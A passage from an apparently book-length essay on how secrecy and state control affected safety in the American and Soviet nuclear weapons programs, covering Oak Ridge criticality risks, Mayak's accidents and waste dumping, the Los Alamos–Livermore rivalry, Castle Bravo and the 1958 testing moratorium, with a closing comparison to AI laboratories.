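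That is nine times the earlier rate, but the explanation was not the only cause of the increase. Feynman had just replaced a manager who was so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But the men devised some of the improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without understanding the numbers they were punching.

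The historian Stanley Goldberg took a kinder view of Groves. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), he wrote that the general understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many things the project needed. Goldberg told Isenstein, for *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (1995), that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together". Isenstein credits Groves with dividing an enormous job into manageable pieces and reassembling them, which allowed the United States to build the bomb in less than three years. On this reading, the compartments helped Groves organize the work as well as keep secrets.

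Goldberg and the scientists were looking at different kinds of work. Most of the project consisted of building and running factories, and a pipefitter can do the job well without knowing what will flow through the pipe. The scientists' complaint has more force in research, where nobody knows in advance what information will matter. The project's speed shows that secrecy did not cripple it, though we cannot know how much faster it might have gone without it. But dividing up a job does not require keeping people ignorant. Groves could have given Oak Ridge the same tasks and also told its staff what made their material dangerous.

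### The green water at Oak Ridge

Feynman's account of Oak Ridge shows what that ignorance could lead to. The plant was beginning to produce tiny amounts of enriched uranium, but its staff kept mismeasuring the share of uranium-235, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. Segrè insisted on visiting to see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually allowed the visit.

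Segrè saw workers at the plant wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode. According to Feynman, the Army took the staff's alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

The Army had considered the danger but had not accounted for the effect of water. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms, and it reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But a bomb relies on fast neutrons. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a far smaller quantity can sustain a chain reaction in solution. Feynman put it at less than a tenth of the amount, then corrected himself to a hundredth. An accident would more likely have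 been a burst of radiation strong enough to kill the people nearby than the explosion Feynman describes.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe quantities for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman went to deliver the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes stacked against the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks could act as one.

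The remedies were simple. The staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart. Deciding what Feynman could tell them was harder. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining how neutrons worked, but Feynman thought nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them. He told the colonel, as Oppenheimer had instructed him to do if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety at the plant unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

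Once they knew the physics, Oak Ridge's engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium accumulate. When Feynman returned months later to check the blueprints, he could not read them. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and saw that he had happened to find a real flaw.

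Feynman gave this first-hand account about thirty years later, to entertain an audience, and he surely polished the dialogue. Other sources confirm his role more than the details of his story. *Searching for a response* (2019), a historical paper about his wartime work, says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor to prevent nuclear accidents. The National Park Service records that he worked there briefly on nuclear safety.

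*Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan, 1985) is more reassuring. Dixon Callihan, who later worked on such hazards at Oak Ridge, was confident that the designers of its gaseous diffusion plant had recognized the danger early and guarded against it as well as they knew how. Both accounts can be true, because gaseous diffusion uses uranium in a gas, while Feynman describes vats of solution. But even at the diffusion plant, formal study of the hazard began only in 1945, and the first experiments followed in early 1946. Louis Slotin guided them at Los Alamos, a few months before his fatal accident.

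Compartmentalization separated the people who understood the hazard at Oak Ridge from the people exposed to it, though it did not create the hazard. The two groups came into contact because of an unrelated measurement problem and because Segrè persisted when he was refused. Oppenheimer was not a regulator and could not close the plant, but he had enough authority that his refusal to take responsibility forced the Army to make a decision it had been avoiding.

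### Questions for a few insiders

The workers never learned of the project's most alarming safety question. In late June 1942 Oppenheimer and eight other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the theory of the bomb. They spent much of their time on Edward Teller's idea for a second kind of weapon, in which a fission explosion would start fusion in a form of hydrogen. That summer Teller noticed that either weapon would create heat unprecedented on Earth. If the heat made nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to cause more, a single test might ignite the whole atmosphere.

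Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that a runaway reaction seemed possible. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them, Teller included, that such a reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because of Teller's very cautious assumptions.

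The physicists were right, and Ord gives them credit for taking the question seriously, but he objects to how they settled it. Secrecy ruled out external review, so the question received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also wanted the bomb for their country, which might have made them too ready to accept a reassuring answer. And he doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had any right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

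Ord thinks the chance of a serious error should have been below 1%, and he is not sure that it was. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was three times as powerful as Los Alamos had calculated after much longer study. The comparison is imperfect, since an error of that size would have mattered in 1942 only if the margin of safety was equally small. But it shows that very good physicists could overlook an important nuclear reaction.

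Secrecy is only a partial excuse. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to build the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. The project had three years before the first test and employed thousands of trusted scientists, so it could have done both without telling outsiders.

The American government also could not easily have told outsiders about a bad result. A German bomb would have carried the same danger, so the government would have had to choose between keeping its secret and warning its enemy. German leaders had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, never gave him a final answer on whether scientists could be absolutely certain of keeping a chain reaction under control.

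Secrecy also kept most scientists out of discussions about the bomb's use. Roosevelt reserved policy for a small committee, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not even to discuss it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on known terms. The petition never reached Truman, and Ord says its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many signers. He calls shutting the scientists out a large mistake, because they had thought about an arms race much longer than the politicians had.

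### What Germany did not learn

Secrecy also had benefits, some of which began before the Army was involved. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. A team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Fermi became very discreet. Segrè said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Emilio Segrè's Interview* that Fermi never mentioned chain reactions when the two went hiking in 1940.

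Two later decisions not to publish may have done more. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and graphite works well if it is pure enough. Fermi found that graphite was suitable, but Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and gave up on it. They never discovered their mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper describing how to make what is now called plutonium.

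Ord, who tells both stories, also gives reasons to doubt their importance. Soviet physicists published accurate results on graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. German scientists had also thought of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, without Turner's help. But a paper by Fermi would have been harder to overlook, so his silence may well have mattered.

Hiding the size of the American program was probably more valuable. Germany decided against a full bomb program in 1942, and Ord thinks it would very likely have expanded its work if it had known what the Americans were doing.

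Not knowing how far Germany had progressed could also make the Americans hurry. In late 1942 they knew so little about the German program that they feared it had been running a reactor for years and could poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 some leading scientists were frightened enough to start theoretical work on such poisons themselves. They had worked out which substances would be most effective before further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

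Most of the benefits of secrecy came from keeping information out of journals and away from foreign governments. The Army could have gained all of them while letting its own workers learn how neutrons behave in water.

### What the Soviet Union learned

Counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks of project information, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to FAS. When Protestant ministers in the South preached about the destructive energy of uranium-235, agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The number of cases was high partly because agents followed up loose talk so diligently.

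Security at Los Alamos was uneven. Censors returned one of Feynman's letters because they took a curious pattern of decimals in it for a code. Meanwhile, workmen had cut a hole in the perimeter fence to avoid walking to the gate, and secret papers were kept in wooden cabinets that anyone could tip backward and empty from below. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs, who lent him a car to visit his dying wife in Albuquerque, had been using that car to carry secrets to Soviet agents.

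Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Dividing the work into compartments could not stop him, because Los Alamos was the one laboratory where people had to talk to each other. He had arrived with the British scientists who joined the project after Britain and the United States combined their efforts. Ord thinks the United States probably could not have built a bomb during the war without the British program, so the merger was well worth it. But it also gave a spy access to the most secret part of the work, and any pooling of sensitive research carries that risk.

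Other sources included David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material totaled 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians usually estimate that it saved the Soviet program one to two years, although nobody can know for sure. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, favors two years, mainly because spies told the Soviets about plutonium in March 1943. Without the spies, the Soviets might not have learned of it until August 1945, when the Americans published an official account.

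Secrecy sometimes worked better against allies and colleagues than against spies. In September 1941, John Cairncross, secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of Britain's report on the bomb. They may have learned its findings before the American scientists did, because Briggs had filed away Washington's copy.

Hiding information could also reveal it. Soviet scientists realized that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists and chemists vanished from the journals. Edits to the official account of August 1945 also gave information away. Groves had commissioned the account to settle what people could discuss, and according to Atomic Archive's reprint, it left out many of the most important phases at Los Alamos for security reasons. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission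 absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

### Secrecy after the war

Congress made wartime secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act transferred the project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called restricted data, which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons and nuclear fuel. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the Commission released it, whereas most other government information is secret only if an official classifies it. Later secret programs copied habits from the wartime project, including hiding their budgets and telling Congress as little as possible. The Los Angeles Review of Books puts the current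 cost of all classification at roughly $20 billion a year.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the exchange of atomic information between the United States and Britain, although Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 to continue their partnership after the war. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. Britain might have wanted one anyway, but the Act broke up the only successful pooling of two national bomb programs and left Britain to repeat work that its own scientists had helped to do.

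Secrecy also hid harm to people outside the Manhattan Project. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so that they could use urine samples to estimate how much workers had absorbed. This was meant to protect the workers, but the patients had nothing to gain from the injections. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994, found no good evidence that any of the patients had given informed consent, with one possible exception.

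Hanford's neighbors were also not told about the plant's radioactive releases. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they released. Hanford's operators deliberately processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days instead of the usual three months or more. This Green Run released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. They had not known about Hanford's much larger routine releases either. Between 1944 and 1947, the plant released nearly 700,000 curies of the same iodine while processing fuel after short cooling times to get plutonium sooner.

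The Green Run had a military purpose that the government could not have announced without alerting the Soviet Union, but the Commission had no such reason for hiding some of its medical records. In April 1947 one of its officials ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The Advisory Committee concluded that the Commission had used secrecy to protect itself from embarrassment and legal claims, even where national security was not at stake.

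## The Soviet plutonium program: haste without profit

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bombs without private companies, so its program had no shareholders, customers or domestic competitors. That makes it a stronger test of the argument for pooling than the Manhattan Project, whose contractors had commercial reputations to protect. The Soviet program exposed its workers and people living nearby to far more radiation than the American program did.

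### Beria's committee

Ord counts only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in the wartime Soviet program when it resumed in 1943, after the German invasion had interrupted it. The program grew after the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, Joseph Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put all atomic work under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief. A new body, the First Main Directorate, ran the laboratories, mines and factories.

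Clause 11 of the edict said that without special permission "no organizations, institutes, or individuals have any right whatsoever to interfere" in the Directorate's work, or to demand information about it. This ruled out an independent regulator. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the Special Committee answered directly to Stalin.

In June 1946 the Soviet government ordered its weapon designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by January 1, 1948, eighteen months away. The designers had to report progress every month. They could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates and charge whatever they spent. To save time, the program's leaders decided to copy the American bombs as closely as possible from stolen designs.

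Uranium was a bigger obstacle than design. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific leader, wanted 200 tonnes of the metal but at first had only 700 grams, according to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, by the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev. Uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. Prisoners and soldiers built the reactor at Mayak, a secret site in the southern Urals, where the construction force reached 45,000 in 1948.

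The reactor started in June 1948, and a chemical plant produced the first plutonium concentrate in February 1949. By August, Mayak had turned it into weapons-grade plutonium, and on August 29 the Soviet Union tested its bomb, twenty months behind schedule. Goncharov and his co-authors stress that the designers had first checked the American design with a full set of their own experiments and calculations. So the program could be careful, at least when the danger was that the bomb might fail.

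### Saving the uranium

In January 1949 the program's leaders had to choose openly between speed and safety. Aluminum tubes inside the Mayak reactor had corroded and were leaking water into the surrounding graphite, and the operators shut the reactor down on January 20. Medvedev describes two ways to repair it.

The safe way to unload the reactor was the normal one, which was to drop the uranium fuel into the pool of water underneath and send it on for processing. This would have damaged the thin casings on many of the fuel pieces, making them unusable, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium to refill the reactor. Nobody knew whether the fuel already contained enough plutonium for one bomb. The leaders chose instead to have the fuel pulled up into the hall above the reactor, where people sorted it by hand and kept the undamaged pieces, even though they knew this would irradiate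 everyone who did it.

The work took 39 days and involved about 39,000 pieces of fuel. According to the memoirs of the chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, the plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners did it. Kurchatov went into the hall himself and inspected fuel piece by piece. Medvedev believes the accident had more victims than Chernobyl, but he has no count of them. The decision is better documented. The leaders made it because they were short of uranium and wanted a bomb, and profit played no part.

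### What the workers received

Scientists measure absorbed radiation in grays. Several grays at once can kill, while the same amount spread over years mainly raises the risk of cancer and other diseases. (For gamma rays, a gray is roughly equal to a sievert, or 100 of the rem used in older American records.)

Workers in Mayak's main plants received an average of about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, as Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, report. In recent decades the average has been no more than 5. Some people accumulated as much as 10 grays over their careers. These figures cover only radiation from outside the body. Workers also inhaled plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when according to Deltour and colleagues they had no respirators. (Medvedev dates the first respirators to 1952.)

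Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, followed 25,757 people who started work at Mayak between 1948 and 1982. The 9,213 hired by the end of 1953 received an average external dose of 690 milligrays, about twelve times the 59 milligrays of those hired after 1972. The study excluded cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects. Each gray of external radiation raised the death rate from other solid cancers by about 12%. At that rate, the average early worker's dose raised the risk of dying from one of these cancers by about 8%.

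Medvedev cites an official total of 2,089 diagnoses of radiation sickness among workers while the plant was establishing plutonium production. Most were presumably chronic cases, since *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a study of 22,377 Mayak workers, counts only 43 who had acute radiation sickness after sudden high exposures. These numbers exclude the prisoners who built the site, because nobody gave them dosimeters. In 1951, for example, doctors treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench in contaminated soil beside the chemical plant, and one of them had received a fatal dose.

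### The river and the tank

Unlike Hanford, which had tanks for its liquid waste, Mayak poured much of its waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total volume at 76 million cubic meters. The waste contained about 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity (a petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second).

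About 98% of this radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). The first Soviet bomb test had already taken place, so the rush to end the American monopoly cannot explain most of the dumping. The plant was now producing for a stockpile. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* estimates from the strontium and cesium in the river that Mayak had recovered about 100 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1951. That would be enough for about 16 spheres of the size used in the fatal Los Alamos experiments.

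The authorities began to restrict use of the river in 1951, and between 1953 and 1961 they moved about 7,500 people away. By then the villagers had received most of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts.

In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of high-level waste at Mayak, and the tank exploded. Standring and colleagues give these figures for the accident:

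- The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels, some seven times as much as the plant had put into the river. About 90% of it settled close to the site.
- The wind spread the rest over 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometers, where 270,000 people lived in 217 settlements.
- The authorities evacuated about 10,200 people.

Soviet authorities moved the people in the worst-hit villages within ten days, but *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates external doses there at 650 to 1,300 milligrays. People in other villages waited up to 250 days to be moved.

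### Twenty-two chain reactions

Plants that process uranium or plutonium can also have criticality accidents of the kind Feynman had tried to prevent at Oak Ridge. The review by McLaughlin and other American and Russian specialists lists all 22 known cases in processing plants up to 2000. These accidents killed nine people.

| Years | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
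| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966–1978 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1979–1999 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 13 Soviet and Russian accidents happened at Mayak. In the first, in March 1953, two operators were moving plutonium solution between vessels that were each limited to 500 grams of plutonium. The log was wrong, and one vessel ended up with about 840 grams. The solution foamed and became hot. The operators had no training in criticality and did not realize what had happened, so they pumped the solution back, diluted it and finished their shift without reporting anything. The plant found out two days later when one of the operators fell ill, and he ended up losing both legs.

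The second accident happened in April 1957. Two months earlier, to save time and reduce contamination, the plant had begun rinsing certain vessels with acid instead of scrubbing them. A crust of uranium built up in one vessel until it started a chain reaction, which killed the operator. The building still had no criticality alarm, and work resumed within days.

Mayak then set up an experiment to measure how much uranium its vessels could safely hold. In January 1958 the experimenters decided to skip the slow procedure for draining the test vessel, and three of them picked it up to pour it out. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the solution and the liquid changed shape as the vessel moved, starting a chain reaction that killed all three within a week.

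McLaughlin and colleagues link the cluster of accidents around 1960 to rapid growth in production that outpaced attention to safety. Much of the danger came from the shape of the equipment. Neutrons escape easily from a long, thin vessel, so a chain reaction dies out, but wider vessels hold more and are cheaper to run. Before 1953, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes because the plants were trying to maximize production. By 1968, the plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

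After the mid-1960s, accidents fell from about one a year in each country to about one every ten years. The plants had also hired criticality specialists, measured safe quantities and written down rules. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (NCSD, 2020), by criticality specialists in the American Nuclear Society, also cites shared lessons and stronger oversight. The last such accident in the United States was in 1978, and the last anywhere was in 1999.

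These improvements came without a change of owner and while the arms race was still going on, which suggests that even hurried state programs can become much safer once their managers decide to pay for it. Two of the 22 accidents happened at plants owned by companies, in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, and Tokaimura, Japan. The other 20 don't show that state plants were more dangerous, because states did most of the work with these materials and nobody has published an accident rate per tonne processed.

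### The people who did not know

The Techa villagers did not know what the plant upstream made or that their water was radioactive, so they went on drinking it, watering their gardens with it and giving it to their animals. A warning might have revealed the plant's purpose, and Medvedev says the authorities put secrecy ahead of the villagers' health.

Secrecy also made it hard for workers to pass on what they had learned. The government forbade them to transfer between atomic sites, and only senior scientists and administrators knew that the other sites existed. The government also sent many released prisoners to the mines of Magadan, in the far northeast, so that they could not talk. An operator who had learned from Mayak's accidents could not take that knowledge to the Siberian Chemical Combine, which had its first accident in 1961. Senior officials could have passed on the lessons, and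 perhaps sometimes did. But even at Mayak, the operator in the 1957 accident had no more criticality training than the men in the 1953 accident.

The lessons did not reach other countries either. Los Alamos published a collection of accident reports in 1967, but it did not include most of the Soviet cases until its 2000 edition, after Russian specialists had answered American questions. Mayak had already had three processing-plant accidents when the first American one happened at Oak Ridge in June 1958. Public reports of those three might have alerted Oak Ridge to the danger, though it might not have acted on them.

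Soviet officials did not publicly acknowledge the 1957 explosion until 1989. The CIA had known about it since around 1959 but also kept quiet, and critics later accused the agency of doing so to avoid alarming Americans who lived near nuclear plants. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that detailed information about Mayak became public only around 1990. American and Russian scientists then jointly studied its workers and neighbors for about thirty years. The US Department of Energy withdrew its long-running support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

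### Dictatorship, poverty or state ownership?

State ownership may not be to blame for what happened at Mayak, because Stalin's government used forced labor in a country that the war had ruined. The American government also owned Hanford, where it made plutonium for weapons, yet *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* describes Mayak's doses as substantially larger. Dictatorship explains much of the difference, since prisoners could not refuse to sort fuel, and villagers could not sue the plant or read about it in a newspaper.

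Poverty explains less of the harm. The uranium shortage mattered a great deal in January 1949, but the state found money for good wages and apartments in Mayak's closed city, where Deltour and colleagues say living conditions were much better than elsewhere. Goncharov and colleagues describe similar privileges for the bomb designers, including extra food while the rest of the country had ration cards. The government could also have afforded to dig wells along the Techa before it began dumping waste there. Ignorance is a better excuse for some of the exposures, since scientists still knew little about the long-term effects of radiation, but it does not excuse the decision to sort the fuel by hand.

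Dictatorship also cannot explain why safety at Mayak improved so much while the Communist Party remained in power, or why American plants had a cluster of criticality accidents in the same years. Both governments wanted as much bomb material as possible and were slow to pay for safer equipment.

The Soviet record therefore shows that ending competition for profit does not make people work carefully, but it does not show that state ownership makes work dangerous. Unlike the Soviet Union, a democracy that took over a dangerous industry would have courts, newspapers and a legislature to restrain it. But they can restrain only what they know about, and in the United States secrecy hid Hanford's releases too.

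## The American weapons laboratories after the war

The American government has owned the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, and the factories that make them, since the Second World War, and no company has ever sold a competing bomb. The program therefore shows how a democracy runs a weapons monopoly for decades after the emergency that created it has passed. Within seven years of the war's end, the government had set up a second laboratory to compete with the first.

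### Public sites, private managers

The postwar arrangement grew out of wartime contracts like DuPont's. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and pays the bills, while a university or company hires the staff and runs the site. The University of California ran Los Alamos. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, began as a division of Los Alamos. In 1949 the telephone company AT&T agreed to manage it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) attributes the change to officials' belief that local managers with industrial connections would be more effective.

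The contracts could divide responsibility in odd ways. Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory at Livermore, California, told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the University of California transferred each bomb to the government on paper just before a test so that the university could say it did not fire bombs.

Contractors can earn fees and lose contracts, but they have no other customers for warheads. Budgets provide some of the incentive that profit provides elsewhere. In *Debate on a comprehensive*, DeWitt (1983) quotes Major General William Hoover, an Energy Department official, telling a congressional subcommittee that the weapons complex was a "totally government-owned, integrated industry". Hoover described its 35,000 employees, its "product line" of warheads, and an investment strategy that called for more staff and more underground tests. He was partly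 joking, and DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who wanted a test ban, quoted him to criticize the complex. But Hoover was asking for money to expand, much as a company's managers would.

### A second laboratory

The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 led President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb, the fusion weapon that Edward Teller had promoted since 1942. Teller thought Los Alamos was not doing enough and campaigned, with Air Force support, for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission resisted. York recalled that the commission feared a second laboratory would draw talent and effort away from existing work, and that it especially did not want Teller to run a laboratory.

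The Commission gave way in 1952, when Ernest Lawrence offered a cheap site at Livermore, a former naval air station that his Berkeley laboratory was already using. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, says the new laboratory opened that September with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000.

Livermore's first designs failed. One of its two tests in Nevada in 1953 left part of the bomb's tower standing, and people at Los Alamos laughed openly. In 1954 its first hydrogen device, which should have yielded about a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT), yielded about a tenth of that. A young company might not have survived such a start, but Livermore kept growing. It had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million before its designs began to succeed.

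York decided that Livermore would always work on extremes, such as the largest, smallest and narrowest bombs, without waiting for the military to ask. The best argument for the rivalry is the Polaris missile warhead that this policy produced. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile within five years. Such a warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of that power, according to an article published by Los Alamos (Bartman, 2023). The Navy deployed Livermore's warhead on its Polaris missiles in 1960.

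The National Academies count more than 50 formal design competitions between the laboratories during the Cold War. They credit the rivalry with smaller warheads and, later, with safety features such as explosives much harder to set off by accident. So competition could improve safety, at least when the government asked for safety and let the laboratories compete to provide it.

Supporters also say that two laboratories can check each other. Los Alamos showed, for example, that a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Livermore was developing, would not work. Bartman quotes Teller as saying that the laboratories "need each other to keep each other honest". But during the Cold War they reviewed each other's work only occasionally and informally, often after a test had failed. They began regular mutual reviews after the United States stopped testing in 1992, when they had fewer new weapons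 to compete for. Their best checking therefore came more from having two groups of experts than from competing.

The Washington Monthly reports that historians think competition also produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. This is harder to believe, since Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen device in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may have made Los Alamos work faster even before Livermore opened.

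Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that Livermore had promised to do different things and then duplicated his laboratory's work. When Livermore did produce something new, he said Los Alamos would have got to it eventually. York conceded part of the point. John Foster, who led Livermore's work on small fission bombs, used to find out what Los Alamos was designing and make a slightly more daring version, until York told him to stop. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* finds that an informal rule against duplication helped shape each laboratory's work. A federal review in 1995 still warned about duplication, according to the American Institute of Physics, but President Clinton kept all three weapons laboratories.

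Lobbying was probably a bigger problem than duplication. York said the laboratories did not decide what the government needed, but they readily recommended weapons. The president personally approved every test, and York remembered only one refusal. Livermore had proposed tests leading to a bomb of perhaps 50 megatons, and the reply was that Eisenhower thought bombs were "too big already".

The US government deliberately created a rivalry between the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, partly because Teller and his allies thought one laboratory was too slow. The two competed for reputation and budgets, even though there were no profits at stake. In the 1980s, one Livermore scientist joked that the Soviets were the competition but Los Alamos was the enemy. A government that is racing another state may see a single laboratory without competition as a problem to fix.

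### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017), the bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons from the fission explosion turn lithium-6 into tritium, another form of hydrogen, which then fuses and releases energy.

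The designers removed much of the lithium-7, the more common isotope, from the fuel and assumed that the rest would contribute nothing. But fast neutrons can make tritium from lithium-7 too, and Ord says the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, while the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* gives 6.

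The Castle Bravo explosion vaporized about ten million tons of sand, coral and water, which formed a radioactive cloud 100 miles wide. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* says that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American military personnel. Rongelap Atoll became uninhabitable. Fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one.

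American doctors treated the exposed islanders but also studied them, seeing a rare chance to measure what fallout does to people. According to the National Security Archive, the directive for this work, known as Project 4.1, allowed staff to discuss the project's purpose and findings only with those who had a "need to know".

York denied that the testers had been casual about fallout. He said nobody had known that winds at different heights could carry the debris in opposite directions, and that no reorganization would have produced anything much better. This is a fair defense of the scientists' predictions but a weaker one of the plan, because the testers could have moved people farther away without knowing exactly what might go wrong. A second laboratory did not prevent the mistake, and the islanders had no independent regulator to ask for a wider safety margin.

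### Stopping the tests

Bravo helped turn the public against testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed health and attacked its critics, while its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

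Eisenhower wanted to stop testing but was reluctant to overrule the Commission. The laboratories' leaders also lobbied him. In 1957, DeWitt says, Teller and Lawrence told him that the Soviets could cheat on a ban and that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs, without fallout, within seven years. (DeWitt noted 26 years later that there still were none.)

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31 if the Soviets did the same. All three nuclear powers hurried to finish more tests before the deadline, and the Soviets continued for a few days after it. Eisenhower (1958) complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. None of the three tested a weapon again until September 1961.

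The moratorium on nuclear testing is the strongest evidence in the American record for central control. Each government owned its country's weapons laboratories and test sites, so its leader could stop the tests with an order. Los Alamos and Livermore did not have to decide whether to stop, whereas the AI laboratories that ignored the 2023 call for a pause each had to worry about what the others would do. But state ownership solved this problem only within each country. The governments still had to trust one another, and they argued about inspections throughout the moratorium.

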